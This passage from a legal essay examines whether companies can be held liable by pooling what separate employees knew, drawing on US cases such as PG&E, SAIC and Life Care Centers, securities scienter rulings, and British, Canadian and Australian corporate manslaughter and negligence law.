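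Pipeline violations are crimes only if they are knowing and willful. The prosecutor had told the grand jury, which decides whether to bring charges, that it could consider the actions of all PG&E's employees and did not need to find one guilty person. PG&E asked Henderson to dismiss the charges because of this instruction. According to Courthouse News, the company's lawyer argued that collective knowledge could not prove specific intent.

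Henderson refused to dismiss the charges in December 2015. Crudo and Schalkwyk explain that he followed *T.I.M.E.-D.C.* because PG&E too had a legal duty to follow safety rules. He reasoned that if employees' knowledge showed that the company had failed to carry out that duty, the company could be said to have willfully disregarded it. He also thought that the prosecutor's instruction had not invited the grand jurors to build a guilty intent out of facts that were each harmless. Nyquist and colleagues add that the ruling was deferential, since a judge can dismiss charges over a mistake in the grand jury proceedings only if it prejudiced the defendant.

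The instructions at trial were stricter. Nyquist and colleagues, citing the judge's order of 26 July 2016, report that the jury could find that PG&E had acted willfully only if a particular employee had done so. Many lawyers still read the verdict as a victory for collective intent. Solow's *What Does A Corporation Have to "Know" To Be Criminally Prosecuted?* says that the court let the jury find willfulness from the company's legal duty, and Law Journal Newsletters' *Utility Company Convicted for Regulatory Violations Based on Corporate Collective Knowledge* (2016) says that the government did not have to prove that any particular employee had a guilty mind. Those descriptions fit the 2015 ruling on the grand jury better than the trial instruction that Nyquist and colleagues cite. Solow also says that the jury could use employees' collective knowledge to decide what PG&E knew, which is consistent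 with requiring one willful employee.

On 9 August 2016, after a trial of five and a half weeks, the jury convicted PG&E of five of the eleven pipeline violations and of obstructing the Safety Board's investigation. The obstruction count concerned a policy under which PG&E had not treated many of its oldest pipelines as high risk. The company had given the Safety Board a copy, then tried to withdraw it, claiming it was an unapproved draft, although PG&E had been following the policy since 2009.

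No individual stood trial. The U.S. Attorney blamed "the choices and priorities set at the top", and Henderson also pointed to deliberate choices when he upheld the verdict that November. EHSCity's *Judge upholds PG&E's convictions on pipeline safety violations* quotes him as saying that jurors could have concluded that employees cut corners to save money despite the dangers. They could also have believed that PG&E chose the cheapest way to inspect old pipes, knowing that it would miss internal defects. Employees who act like this know much more than A, B and C did.

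In January 2017, Henderson fined PG&E $3 million, the most the law allowed for six counts. Prosecutors had originally sought $562 million, according to KQED. Henderson also sentenced the company to five years' probation under an outside monitor and 10,000 hours of community service, including 2,000 by high-level employees. The U.S. Attorney's Office reported in *PG&E Ordered To Develop Compliance And Ethics Program* that he also ordered PG&E to spend up to $3 million on advertisements about its crimes.

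FedEx raised the same objection in the same federal district in 2016. Prosecutors had accused it of conspiring with online pharmacies to deliver illegal prescriptions, a charge far removed from a breach of safety rules. The judge cited Henderson's ruling and declined to dismiss the charges. Crudo and Schalkwyk took this as the first use of collective intent in a criminal case outside regulatory offenses. Nyquist and colleagues doubt it, because the government's brief suggests that prosecutors meant the instructions to cover only knowledge. The case ended before the judge had to decide how to instruct the trial jury.

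### The Justice Department steps back

Federal prosecutors have since become less willing to rely on such theories. On 9 June 2025 the Justice Department issued guidelines for enforcing the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which prohibits bribing foreign officials. The department told prosecutors to focus on cases in which individuals had committed crimes and "not attribute nonspecific malfeasance to corporate structures". The next day Matthew Galeotti, then head of its Criminal Division, said enforcement should focus on individual misconduct, not on "collective knowledge theories".

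Galeotti and the Deputy Attorney General, Todd Blanche, went further at a conference in December 2025, according to Nyquist and colleagues. Both said that prosecutors should generally seek a criminal resolution against a company only if they also had enough evidence to charge an individual whose conduct they could fairly attribute to the company. Galeotti said that the department did not want to hold companies liable for diffuse knowledge, though he allowed that there might be exceptions.

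These statements guide prosecutors but do not change what courts may do. For years, the department had also favored charging individuals. A 2015 memorandum by Sally Yates, then Deputy Attorney General, pressed prosecutors to do so, and Solow saw some irony in the PG&E case going ahead without an individual defendant. Nyquist and colleagues, who work at a law firm that defends companies, suggested in March 2026 that the department was probably giving up collective intent more than collective knowledge. They thought the practical change might be small because courts had rarely accepted collective intent.

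They also warned companies not to relax, because policies can change before the time limit for bringing charges runs out, and prosecutors might argue that a company's own policies show a culpable state of mind. Companies that deliberately keep departments apart are at particular risk. Solow argues that prosecutors don't need collective intent to prosecute them, because an employee who arranged the separation to avoid liability would have made the company willfully blind, and prosecutors could charge the company for that employee's deliberate act.

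## American courts that refuse to build guilt from innocent pieces

Some American courts do not accept that a company knows the sum of what its employees know. A leading decision against this doctrine concerned a consultant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that regulates civilian nuclear material.

### A consultant with conflicting clients

In 1992 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) hired Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), a large engineering and science contractor, to help it set rules for recycling slightly radioactive material from nuclear sites. The NRC wanted impartial advice, so SAIC promised to avoid work that might create a conflict of interest and to report at once any conflict it discovered. SAIC certified that it had no conflicts, and did so again each time the contract was changed and in a second contract in 1999.

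SAIC was also working for companies cleaning up a Department of Energy site at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where there were plans to sell recycled material. One of its vice presidents worked on the NRC project while sitting on the board of a trade association for recyclers of radioactive metal. According to the government, an SAIC employee pasted material from an NRC report into a report for an Oak Ridge client. In October 1999 a member of the public raised the conflict at an NRC meeting. The agency asked SAIC about its other work and then ordered it to stop.

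The government sued SAIC under the False Claims Act, a civil statute that makes contractors who knowingly submit false claims pay three times the government's loss, plus penalties. "Knowingly" covers actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. The trial judge told jurors to treat everything SAIC's employees knew as "one collective pool of information". Jurors could find that SAIC had acted knowingly if the pool gave a reasonably complete picture of false claims, or if a single employee knew of a conflict or was reckless about one. The jury found 60 false claims and 17 false statements, and SAIC owed about $6.5 million, of which only $78 was for breach of contract.

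In *United States of America v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), Judge Tatel of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the $78 but threw out the fraud judgment. He objected that the instruction let the government prove guilty knowledge by "piecing together scraps of 'innocent' knowledge" from people who might never have had contact with one another. Jurors could have found SAIC liable even if they thought no employee knew, or was reckless in not knowing, about both the NRC contract and the conflicting work, and even if they thought SAIC had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts. Tatel called this "negligence or mistake by another name", and Congress had not meant the statute to punish honest mistakes.

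If the coatings firm had sold its product to the Army and certified that the coating gave off no toxic gas in normal use, the trial judge's instruction would have let jurors pool what A, B and C knew and find that the firm knowingly lied. Tatel's ruling would have required more than that pooled knowledge.

The government relied on Bank of New England, in which the appeals court had approved a similar instruction. Tatel replied that the bank's guilty intent had depended on particular employees, while the SAIC jurors could find the whole mental state from employees' pooled knowledge. He overstated the difference, because the bank's jurors could also have based willfulness on the bank's "flagrant organizational indifference".

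His second, better reply is that Congress had already dealt with the bank judges' worry that companies would escape liability by dividing up knowledge. Its definition of "knowingly" covers deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard. If a contractor's structure kept it from learning facts that made its claims false, a plaintiff could use this as evidence of either. The two decisions are closer on this point than they look, because a bank that was flagrantly indifferent to the reporting rules and a contractor that was reckless about its conflicts would both lose.

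The government also argued that the instruction had made no difference, because some SAIC employees knew about both the NRC's rules and the other clients. Tatel agreed that a jury could have found SAIC liable on that evidence alone. But the government's lawyers had repeatedly invoked collective knowledge in their closing arguments, and he could not be confident that the jurors had ignored that theory.

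### How much one employee must know

When the case returned to the trial court, the government made a more modest argument, that it needed only one employee who knew of a conflict and another who knew that the conflict rules were important to the NRC's decision to pay. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2013), Chief Judge Roberts rejected this as the same theory again. The government had to show either that one employee knew both things or that SAIC had been reckless or deliberately ignorant.

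Roberts then went through the evidence employee by employee. Several people knew that the Oak Ridge work overlapped with the NRC's, but nothing showed that they knew what SAIC had promised the NRC. A manager of the 1992 contract might have known about the promise, but nothing showed that he knew it affected payment. Only Michael McKenzie-Carter, a scientist who had worked on both NRC contracts and heard about the other projects, might have known all of this. He said he had considered whether there was a conflict and decided there wasn't, but Roberts thought a jury could disbelieve him.

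The government also remained free to argue that SAIC's structure had kept it ignorant. SAIC had a system for checking conflicts, but witnesses said that it omitted some business relationships, described some work incompletely and left relevant keywords off some descriptions. Roberts held that a jury could find recklessness or deliberate ignorance on this evidence, and he refused to end the case without a trial. SAIC had not escaped liability just because its employees knew different facts. A company that sets up a system to combine information may have to answer for the system's defects.

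Tatel had taken the phrase about scraps from an earlier case involving Westinghouse, which ran much of the government's Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina. James Smith, a Westinghouse manager, helped select a subcontractor for a training program. One of the subcontractor's employees had been working as Smith's "right-hand man" and had seen confidential papers about the project, which gave the subcontractor an unfair advantage. The subcontractor certified that it had no conflict of interest. William Bowers, a Westinghouse procurement specialist, passed the certificate on to the Department of Energy.

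In *US ex rel. Edwin P. Harrison v. Westinghouse Savannah River Company* (2003), Westinghouse argued that it was not liable because no single employee knew about both the conflict and the certificate. Judge Shedd upheld a $195,000 penalty. He reasoned that if one person had to know both, companies would set up separate offices that did nothing but sign certificates. It was enough that Smith, on the evidence, knew all the facts that made the certificate false, because the court could combine his knowledge with Bowers's act of submitting it.

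Shedd said he would have needed the collective knowledge doctrine only if Smith's knowledge had been innocent too. Smith might, for example, have known that the subcontractor had seen confidential papers but not that it was bidding. Under this approach, the person who signs a false statement need not know it is false, but someone at the company must. The coatings firm would be in Westinghouse's position if the chemist had worked out the danger and a colleague had unknowingly certified the product as safe. It isn't in that position because the facts are split among A, B and C.

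Roberts's test is harder for the government to meet in one respect, because the employee who knows of the conflict must also know that it matters to payment. Scientists and engineers who never read the contract may well not know that.

### A death at a nursing home

The fraud cases are about false statements. A prosecution in Massachusetts raised the same question about a physical danger.

Julia McCauley, who had brain damage and dementia, lived in a nursing home in Acton. In 1999 staff found her in her wheelchair between the two sets of front doors. A doctor ordered her to always wear a bracelet that would set off an alarm and temporarily lock the doors if she came near them. A nurse was supposed to check the bracelet every night and record the check on a monthly treatment sheet.

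According to the prosecution's evidence, which the company did not accept as true, this arrangement broke down in early 2004:

- In January, the director of nursing asked an administrative employee to "clean up" the treatment sheets. The employee misunderstood and deleted many doctors' orders, including the one for McCauley's bracelet.
- Two nurses were supposed to check the sheets independently each month. Two did so in February, one in March and none in April. The missing order stayed missing.
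- Gayle Edwards, a nursing supervisor, did one of the February checks and the only March check. Colleagues said they had discussed the deletions with her, but she denied having known of them when she did the checks.
- McCauley's regular nurses knew that she was supposed to wear the bracelet. At least two employees knew that she had repeatedly tried to leave.
- On the night of 16 April, a substitute nurse who did not know McCauley covered her unit, which was short of staff. He looked for a bracelet only when the treatment sheet listed one.

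Shortly before seven the next morning, an aide wheeled McCauley to the nurses' station near the entrance. McCauley was not wearing the bracelet. A few minutes later she went out through the front doors, fell down eight steps and died of her injuries.

Prosecutors charged the company that ran the home, but none of its employees, with neglect and involuntary manslaughter. Manslaughter required wanton or reckless conduct, which prosecutors planned to prove by combining what the staff had known and done. In *Commonwealth v. Life Care Centers of America, Inc.* (2010), Justice Cowin of the state's highest court held that they could not. She wrote that a company is reckless only if at least one employee is, and called it "illogical" to turn several people's negligence into a company's recklessness. She also thought it might be unconstitutional to impose the stigma of a conviction when nobody in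 the company was guilty enough to deserve one. The company said that if convicted it would lose its Medicare and Medicaid licenses, which would destroy the business.

Cowin's logic is convincing for carelessness. A nurse who forgets to check a sheet has not consciously ignored a danger, and neither have five such nurses. The logic is less obviously right for knowledge, which the prosecutors also wanted to combine. Anyone who knew that McCauley kept trying to leave, that nobody was checking her bracelet and that she was sitting near the front doors would have been reckless to walk away.

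Cowin acknowledged that Massachusetts courts pool employees' knowledge in civil cases, but said that even there they do not create a mental state by combining employees' actions. In her view, the bank case differed because the crime required little more than knowledge. Manslaughter also requires someone to disregard a danger. Pooling might show that the company had all the facts about the danger to McCauley, but not that anyone had decided to take the risk.

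The treatment sheet worked somewhat like the computer in Hiller and Randall's police example. Whichever nurse was on duty was supposed to find the doctor's order there. After the deletion, the regular nurses knew as much about McCauley as before, but a substitute could no longer get that knowledge from the sheet. The clearest fault was in the home's monthly checks. Under Cowin's rule, prosecutors would have to find someone who had been reckless about those checks or about McCauley herself. Edwards might have been that person, and another judge had already ruled, in a decision Cowin did not review, that the case could proceed on the basis of her conduct.

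### False statements to investors

In securities cases, courts have had to decide whose state of mind counts when a company misleads its investors. The investors must prove scienter, which means an intent to deceive or recklessness about the truth. Since 1995, their complaint has also had to state specific facts that support a "strong inference" of scienter. The Supreme Court has held that this inference must be at least as convincing as any innocent explanation. Investors usually have to meet this standard before they can demand the company's internal documents, so many of the leading decisions settle only whether a suit may continue, not whether anyone committed fraud.

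Most courts agree that pooling what employees know is not enough to show that a company had a culpable state of mind. In *First Equity*, a 1988 case that Nyquist and colleagues quote, a federal trial court in New York accepted that a company may be treated as knowing what its employees collectively know. But the judge wrote that this did not mean the company had a culpable state of mind when no employee had one. In 2005, a judge in the same district took the opposite view in a case about the telephone company WorldCom, but Cowin considered this a minority position.

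Courts that require a guilty individual disagree about who that can be. Abril and Olazábal (2006), in *The Locus of Corporate Scienter*, describe a strict ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, in a suit against Apple. Steve Jobs had promoted a new computer, the G4 Cube, and predicted sales of 800,000 in its first year. Investors claimed that engineers and senior managers knew about production problems that threatened the product. The court upheld the dismissal, approving a rule that only the scienter of the person who makes a statement counts, even if another officer knows the statement is false.

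The Fifth Circuit's 2004 decision in *Southland* also counts officials who order or approve a statement, or who supply information or wording for it. The Sixth Circuit seemed to go further in a 2005 case about Firestone tires. Abril and Olazábal read that decision as allowing a suit whenever one person speaks for the company and another knows that the statement is false.

The Sixth Circuit later retreated to what Simpson Thacher's *Sixth Circuit Adopts a "Middle Ground" Formulation* (2014) describes as a compromise. In *In re Omnicare, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2014), the court listed three groups whose state of mind could count: whoever made the statement; anyone who ordered it, helped prepare it, supplied information for it or approved it; and directors and senior managers who tolerated it after it came out. The list closely follows a rule Abril and Olazábal had proposed.

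Suppose the coatings firm tells its investors that its product is safe at any temperature. The table shows whether the firm would have scienter under each rule if only the people named in the column heading knew anything relevant.

| Rule | The person who makes the statement knows it is false | The chemist who supplied the data knows it is false | A director finds out later and lets it stand | A, B and C each know one fact |
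|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Yes | No | No | No |
| *Southland* | Yes | Yes | Probably not | No |
| *Omnicare* | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Even the Sixth Circuit has not always applied its list generously. Simpson Thacher's *Sixth Circuit* (2016) describes a case against the cable maker General Cable. The investors had adequately alleged that an executive, Sandoval, knew for months about theft and accounting errors in Brazil but did not report them to the company. The court attributed his knowledge to General Cable, but not his state of mind, because he had not made a public misstatement himself. This is hard to reconcile with a list that includes people who supply information.

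Another group of cases concerns whether investors must name the guilty person. Tellabs, which made equipment for fiber-optic networks, told investors that demand for its main product was still growing and that the product's successor was "available now". The investors alleged that Tellabs was sending customers large amounts of equipment they hadn't ordered, and that it shipped no units of the successor in the roughly six months covered by their complaint.

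In *Makor Issues & Rights, Ltd. v. Tellabs Inc.* (2008), Judge Posner of the Seventh Circuit explained why a false statement need not be a fraud. A clerk might overstate the company's earnings by accident, and executives might repeat the figure in good faith. Even if they were careless not to catch the mistake, the company would have no scienter. But suppose, he wrote, that General Motors announced that it had sold a million SUVs in 2006 and the true number was zero. Outsiders might not know which officials had approved the announcement, but they could be confident that those officials knew it was false. Posner found it almost as hard to believe that nobody in Tellabs's senior management knew the truth about its two most important products, and he let the suit continue.

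In the SUV example, the size of the lie is evidence that at least one person is guilty. The inference does not depend on adding up what different employees know. The Second Circuit took a similar approach in Judge Walker's opinion in *Teamsters Local 445 Freight Division Pension Fund v. Dynex Capital Inc.* (2008). Investors did not have to name the guilty person, but their facts had to support a strong inference that "someone whose intent could be imputed to the corporation" had scienter (quoted in McGuireWoods, *Second Circuit Affirms Securities Fraud Plaintiff's Ability to Plead Corporate Scienter*, 2008). The facts in that case did not support such an inference.

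The investor in *Jackson v. Abernathy* (2020) had not either, though he could point to particular employees who knew of a hazard. Kimberly-Clark and a company it had spun off sold surgical gowns for use in treating patients with diseases such as Ebola, and advertised them as meeting the highest protection standard. In a separate consumer case in California, three employees testified that the companies knew of problems with the gowns. One of them, the president of Kimberly-Clark's healthcare division, had held a meeting about failed tests. Another had prepared documents on the failures for senior executives. The California jury found that the companies had intentionally misled customers.

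The Second Circuit still refused to let the investor's suit continue, because he had shown no "connective tissue" between the three employees and the statements to investors. The employees had also tried to raise the alarm, which suggested that they did not intend to deceive anyone. The judges accepted that senior officers who ignored the warnings might have acted fraudulently. But the investor had identified only one such officer, the chief executive, and had not appealed the trial judge's finding that the evidence against him was too weak.

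This reasoning puts investors in a difficult position. The employees who knew of the failures had acted honestly and so lacked scienter, and the investor could not show that the executives had known enough. Yet people at these companies knew far more about the hazard than anyone at the coatings firm did. The company usually holds the documents that would show who received the warnings, and investors cannot get them until the court lets their suit continue. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Second Circuit Opinion on Corporate Scienter in Securities Fraud Class Actions* (2020) predicted that the decision would give companies "powerful tools" to get such suits dismissed. However, the judges did not rule that the companies were honest, and they noted that the consumer case might depend on the states of mind of different people.

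### Why courts want one guilty mind

The main argument for these refusals is that guilt requires certain thoughts to be in the same mind. To lie, someone must know the truth and choose to say something else. If one employee knows the truth and another unknowingly says something false, the company has made a false statement, but nobody has lied. Posner warned that attributing every employee's mistake to the company in fraud cases would give it a state of mind that none of its employees had.

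Judges also worry that combining what different employees know would erase the line between fraud and carelessness for companies alone. Tatel feared that the SAIC jurors had concluded that the standard for knowledge was lower for a corporation than for a person. This problem is worse for larger companies. If a company has 40,000 employees, almost any mistaken statement it makes will contradict something one of them knows.

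*The Mythology of Aggregate Corporate Knowledge* (1997), by the lawyers Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein, argues that the cases usually cited for the collective knowledge doctrine do not really establish it. The evidence against one head teller in the Bank of New England case gives their argument some support.

The argument about a single mind is weaker when a company has formally reached a conclusion. List and Pettit's board, which votes on premises rather than conclusions, could record in its minutes that a product is dangerous although every director privately thinks it is safe. If the board then sold the product anyway, a strict one-person rule might clear the company of recklessness. Such cases must be rare, and the coatings firm is not one of them, because it had no official position on the danger.

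### The advantage of not knowing

Diamantis raises a stronger objection, that requiring one knowing employee rewards companies for leaving information scattered. Shedd saw this danger in the idea of separate certifying offices. In 1986, a Senate committee had already complained of "ostrich-like" corporate officers who avoided learning of their subordinates' false claims. Congress responded by adding deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard to the definition of "knowingly" in the False Claims Act.

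That solution works only where the law accepts something less than actual knowledge. Under the securities statute, for example, a company that makes a false prediction is liable only if it actually knew the prediction was false. Even where recklessness is enough, the solution can fail. If a company kept its departments apart for years without anyone considering the risk, its managers may have been careless but not reckless.

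Courts also differ on whether an organization can be reckless when no individual is. Tatel said that jurors could find SAIC reckless based on its "systems and structure" as well as its employees' conduct. Abril and Olazábal quote a 1985 New York decision that describes a similar possibility in securities law, where management "recklessly failed to set up a procedure" for getting correct information out, though in that situation at least the managers were at fault. Cowin's rule for manslaughter requires at least one reckless employee. This stricter rule is easier to defend for a crime than for a civil claim, but it makes it hard to convict a nursing home where everyone was slightly careless about the same patient.

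Pooling would encourage companies to combine the information they already have, but it would also give them a reason not to collect more, because each new fact would add to what a court could say they knew. If the coatings firm surveyed customers about their ovens and then failed to compare the answers with its laboratory notes, it would be worse off in court than a competitor that had never asked. Liability for recklessly failing to find out partly avoids this problem, because the competitor can be held liable too.

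The two sides partly agree. Cowin accepted that civil courts can combine employees' knowledge, and Shedd combined one employee's knowledge with another's act. Posner did not require investors to name the guilty executive, and Tatel allowed a company's structure to count as evidence against it. On the other side, courts that pool knowledge have mostly refused to pool intent. In a March 2026 review of the criminal cases, Nyquist and colleagues concluded that pooled knowledge rarely decides them, because most of the crimes require some intent beyond knowledge.

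The sides still disagree about laws under which knowledge alone is enough, and about companies whose departments failed to share information through ordinary carelessness. The legal philosopher Alexander Sarch has proposed a separate rule for companies that block information from reaching the people who need it.

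## Britain, Canada, Australia and Germany: judging how a firm organizes its knowledge

American courts have mostly argued over whether to combine what individual employees know. Lawmakers and judges in several other countries have paid more attention to how a company manages safety and shares information. Britain moved in this direction after prosecutors failed to convict anyone over a ferry disaster.

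### The Herald of Free Enterprise

On 6 March 1987, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge, in Belgium, for Dover with its bow doors open. Water flooded the car deck and the ship capsized within minutes. The British government's summary, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*, gives the death toll as 193, five more than the official inquiry could confirm.

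The assistant bosun, whose job was to close the doors, was asleep in his cabin. The bosun, probably the last person to leave the car deck, left them open because closing them had never been one of his duties. The chief officer was supposed to make sure someone closed them, but he thought he saw the assistant bosun coming and went to the bridge. Captain David Lewry could not see the doors from there. Nobody had reported a problem, so under the company's standing orders he was to assume that the ship was ready for sea.

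Mr Justice Sheen, who led the inquiry, found that the company's ships had put to sea with bow or stern doors open at least five times before. In 1983 it happened on a sister ship, the *Pride of Free Enterprise*, because the assistant bosun had fallen asleep. Managers knew about some of these sailings but did not tell the captains of other ships. Lewry told the inquiry that if he had heard of them, he would have insisted on a report that the doors were closed. He knew that he sailed without any such check, and managers ashore knew that crews sometimes forgot the doors, which together showed that the company was relying on luck for the doors to be closed.

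Some captains had seen the danger. In 1985 the captain of the *Pride* sent a memo asking for lights on the bridge to show whether the doors were closed. The memo went to several managers for comment. One asked whether the captains needed an indicator to tell them whether "the deck storekeeper is awake and sober". Another wrote, "Nice but don't we already pay someone!" When a captain repeated the request in 1986, the reply was that the seaman closing the doors would be standing at the controls and watching them. The company put lights on its other ships within days of the disaster.

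The ferry company therefore knew much more than the coatings firm. It resembled a firm in which A, B and C each held one fact, but a chemist also sent memos about the danger and managers wrote jokes in the margins. Sheen blamed all of management, from the directors down to the junior superintendents, and said the company was "infected with the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom.

### The trial

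In June 1989 prosecutors charged the company and seven people, from the assistant bosun up to directors, with manslaughter. The company, by then called P&O European Ferries, argued that only a human being could commit that crime. Mr Justice Turner rejected this argument in 1990. But under the identification doctrine, the company could be guilty only if someone senior enough to count as the company was also guilty.

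At the time, a person was reckless if they gave no thought to an obvious and serious risk. P&O captains testified that the danger of sailing with the doors open had not occurred to them. Witnesses from other shipping lines described the extra precautions they took, but none said that P&O's system created an obvious risk. This evidence is hard to reconcile with the requests for warning lights, though a captain can want a light without thinking it obviously dangerous to sail without one.

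Turner refused to let the prosecution fill the gap by combining the faults of several people. On 19 October 1990 he directed the jury to acquit the company and five of the seven individuals. Prosecutors then dropped the case against the remaining two, both crew members.

English judges confirmed this refusal after a train crash. In September 1997 a high-speed train from Swansea passed a red signal at Southall, in west London, and hit a freight train, killing seven people. The driver had missed two warning signals. The train had two safety systems designed to prevent this mistake, but both were off, and he was alone in the cab. The judge ruled that the train company could not be guilty of manslaughter unless a person who embodied the company was also guilty. He later fined the company £1.5 million for "a serious fault of senior management" after it pleaded guilty to a safety offense.

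In *Attorney General's Reference No 2 of 1999* (2000), the Court of Appeal upheld that ruling. The Attorney General had argued, among other things, that a series of minor management failures could together amount to gross negligence. The judges said aggregation had no proper role. They quoted Lord Justice Bingham, who had said in an earlier case about the ferry that evidence against one defendant cannot strengthen the case against another.

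In the same judgment, the court held that prosecutors can prove manslaughter by gross negligence without evidence of the defendant's state of mind. This makes its refusal to aggregate harder to defend than Justice Cowin's in the Massachusetts nursing home case. Her case concerned recklessness, which requires someone to disregard a danger, whereas gross negligence depends on how far conduct fell below a proper standard. A train company's conduct can fall far below that standard even if each manager's fell only a little below it.

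### From a guilty director to a management failure

The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, had also rejected aggregation, partly because the idea did not go far enough. Prosecutors would still have had to investigate what each senior manager did and thought, and courts would have struggled when those managers believed different things. The commission thought it was often easier to say what a company had failed to do than which person had failed to do it.

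In 1996 the Law Commission proposed a new offense based on "management failure", modeled on employers' long-standing duty to provide a safe system of work. In a Scottish case of 1839, a quarry owner had to pay an injured worker because the blasting routine gave people too little time to get clear, even though the man who fired the shot had done nothing wrong. The commission gave the example of a truck driver who causes a fatal crash. The driver's carelessness alone would not make the company guilty, but the company might be guilty if the driver was exhausted from overtime and it had no adequate way of monitoring hours.

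Parliament adopted a version of this proposal in the *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007*. An organization commits the offense if the way it manages or organizes its activities causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of a duty of care. A breach is gross if the conduct falls far below what one could reasonably expect. The government's *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 Explanatory Notes* explain that an organization's guilt no longer depends on any individual's guilt.

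The Act still requires that the way senior managers run or organize the company's activities be "a substantial element" of the breach. A company would probably escape conviction if its directors had set up a good safety system and a local supervisor had secretly abandoned it. But the solicitor Guy Bastable, quoted in *Extract from an article on corporate manslaughter act 2007*, says that the Act allows the prosecution to combine the failings of several senior managers.

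Jurors must consider whether the organization broke health and safety law, how serious the failure was and how great a risk of death it created. They may also consider attitudes, policies and accepted practices that encouraged the failure or led people to tolerate it. In the ferry case, the managers' replies to the captains would have been strong evidence of such attitudes, as would the fact that nobody had told Lewry about the earlier sailings. Prosecutors would not have had to show that any one director knew about both the replies and the failure to tell Lewry.

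The Act could also apply to the coatings firm, because manufacturers owe customers a duty of care when they supply goods. If a customer died, jurors would ask whether the firm's senior managers had run product safety so badly that nobody compared the ingredients with how customers used the product. They would not have to decide whether the firm knew about the gas. They could not convict the firm merely because a reasonable system missed this combination.

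Small companies are still easier to convict. The first company convicted under the Act, Cotswold Geotechnical Holdings in 2011, had eight employees and a single director who closely controlled its work. The Act covers only deaths, so if the fumes had permanently injured a hundred customers without killing any, prosecutors would have had to use other laws.

### Widening the search for one guilty person

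For other crimes, Parliament still requires a guilty individual but has widened the class of people whose guilt can be attributed to the firm. CMS's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* explains that Parliament extended the senior-manager rule to every offense in 2026, keeping the test it adopted for economic crimes in 2023. According to Wallace's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the extended rule covers partnerships as well as companies and applies to offenses under the law of any part of the United Kingdom.

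Withers' *Crime and Policing Act 2026* notes that a manager's function matters, not their title. Apparent authority is enough, and the company need not have authorized the crime or known about it. Mondaq adds that prosecutors can still use the identification doctrine instead.

But the senior manager must have committed the offense, which includes having the mental state it requires. Suppose the coatings firm promotes A, B and C to run purchasing, sales and research, making all three senior managers. If a crime requires knowledge that the product is dangerous, none of them has committed it, so the firm hasn't either.

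Liability under this rule also doesn't depend on how well a firm handles information. Osborne Clarke points out that good compliance procedures are no defense, and that a company can be liable even when it was the victim of its manager's crime. A company with terrible procedures is not liable as long as no senior manager is guilty, which gives it some reason to keep bad news from senior managers.

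A company's procedures do matter under another group of British offenses. In *Progress or stagnation*, Ma and Ryder (2025) describe a shift toward making companies liable for failing to prevent bribery, tax evasion and fraud. These laws encourage companies to set up controls, but they apply only if an employee or someone else connected with the company has committed the underlying crime, and A, B and C have committed none.

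English-law judges have sometimes been flexible about whose knowledge counts as the company's. In *Meridian*, a 1995 appeal from New Zealand that the Court of Appeal discussed, two investment managers bought a large block of shares with funds their company managed. The board did not know, and the company failed to disclose the holding as the law required. Lord Hoffmann held that the company knew of the holding as soon as the person with authority to make the deal did. Otherwise, a company could have avoided its duty of prompt disclosure by not telling its board. This approach lets a court choose whose knowledge counts based on a statute's purpose, but it does not let the court combine what two people know.

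### Canada and Australia add up conduct

Canada changed its law after an explosion at the Westray coal mine in Nova Scotia killed 26 miners in 1992 and the prosecution that followed collapsed. Since 2004, section 22.1 of its Criminal Code has set out two requirements for convicting an organization of a crime of negligence:

- One representative acting within the scope of their authority committed the offense, or two or more did things that would have made one of them guilty "if it had been the conduct of only one representative".
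- The senior officer responsible for that part of the organization's activities, or the senior officers "collectively", departed markedly from the standard of care that could reasonably be expected to prevent the offense.

Representatives include employees, directors, agents and contractors. The Canadian government illustrated the first requirement with a factory that has three safety systems. An employee who turned off all three would probably face prosecution if someone died. If three employees each turned off one system, thinking the other two were still on, perhaps none of them would be criminally negligent. But the company, through them, would have turned off all three.

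This is close to the coatings example, except that each factory employee did something at least slightly unsafe, and the section adds those acts together. In the coatings example, A, B and C bought ingredients, took orders and ran a laboratory. If a court imagines one representative who did all this and also knew everything the three knew, that representative was clearly careless to let the product go on sale. If the imaginary representative has only their conduct and not their knowledge, there may be nothing careless to add up. The section mentions conduct but does not specify what the representative knows.

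Under the second requirement, senior officers at the coatings firm would have to have fallen well short of what one could expect of people in charge of product safety. A separate section, 22.2, covers crimes that require intent or knowledge. For the firm to be guilty under that section, a single senior officer must commit the crime, direct others to commit it while having the guilty state of mind, or know that it is happening and fail to take reasonable steps to stop it.

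Australia's federal Criminal Code also allows a company to be negligent even if no individual was. Under section 12.4, this is possible provided that the company's conduct is negligent "when viewed as a whole", which a court judges by "aggregating the conduct of any number of its employees, agents or officers". Criminal negligence in Australia requires conduct that falls so far short of reasonable care, and carries such a high risk, that it deserves criminal punishment.

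The section then identifies two kinds of evidence of a company's negligence: inadequate management or supervision, and failure to provide "adequate systems for conveying relevant information to relevant persons" in the company. Few statutes describe the coatings firm's problem so exactly. The prosecution could argue that the firm was negligent because it had no system for passing C's laboratory results to the people who dealt with customers, without claiming that anyone knew what the results meant for those customers. But the section helps only with offenses for which negligence is enough, and most serious federal crimes require more.

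### Corporate culture

For crimes of intention, knowledge or recklessness, section 12.3 of Australia's Criminal Code attributes the required mental state to a company that "expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorised or permitted" the offense. Prosecutors can prove this through the board or a senior manager. They can also prove it by showing that the company had a corporate culture that encouraged, tolerated or led to breaking the law in question, or that it failed to maintain a culture that required compliance. The Code defines corporate culture as an attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice in the company or the relevant part of it.

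A written safety policy would therefore not protect a firm whose staff all knew that managers wanted them to ignore it. The ferry company might have been liable under such a rule. The coatings firm is less likely to be, because departments that innocently fail to exchange facts do not amount to a culture of breaking the law. A prosecutor would need evidence of something worse, such as a habit of launching products without legally required safety checks.

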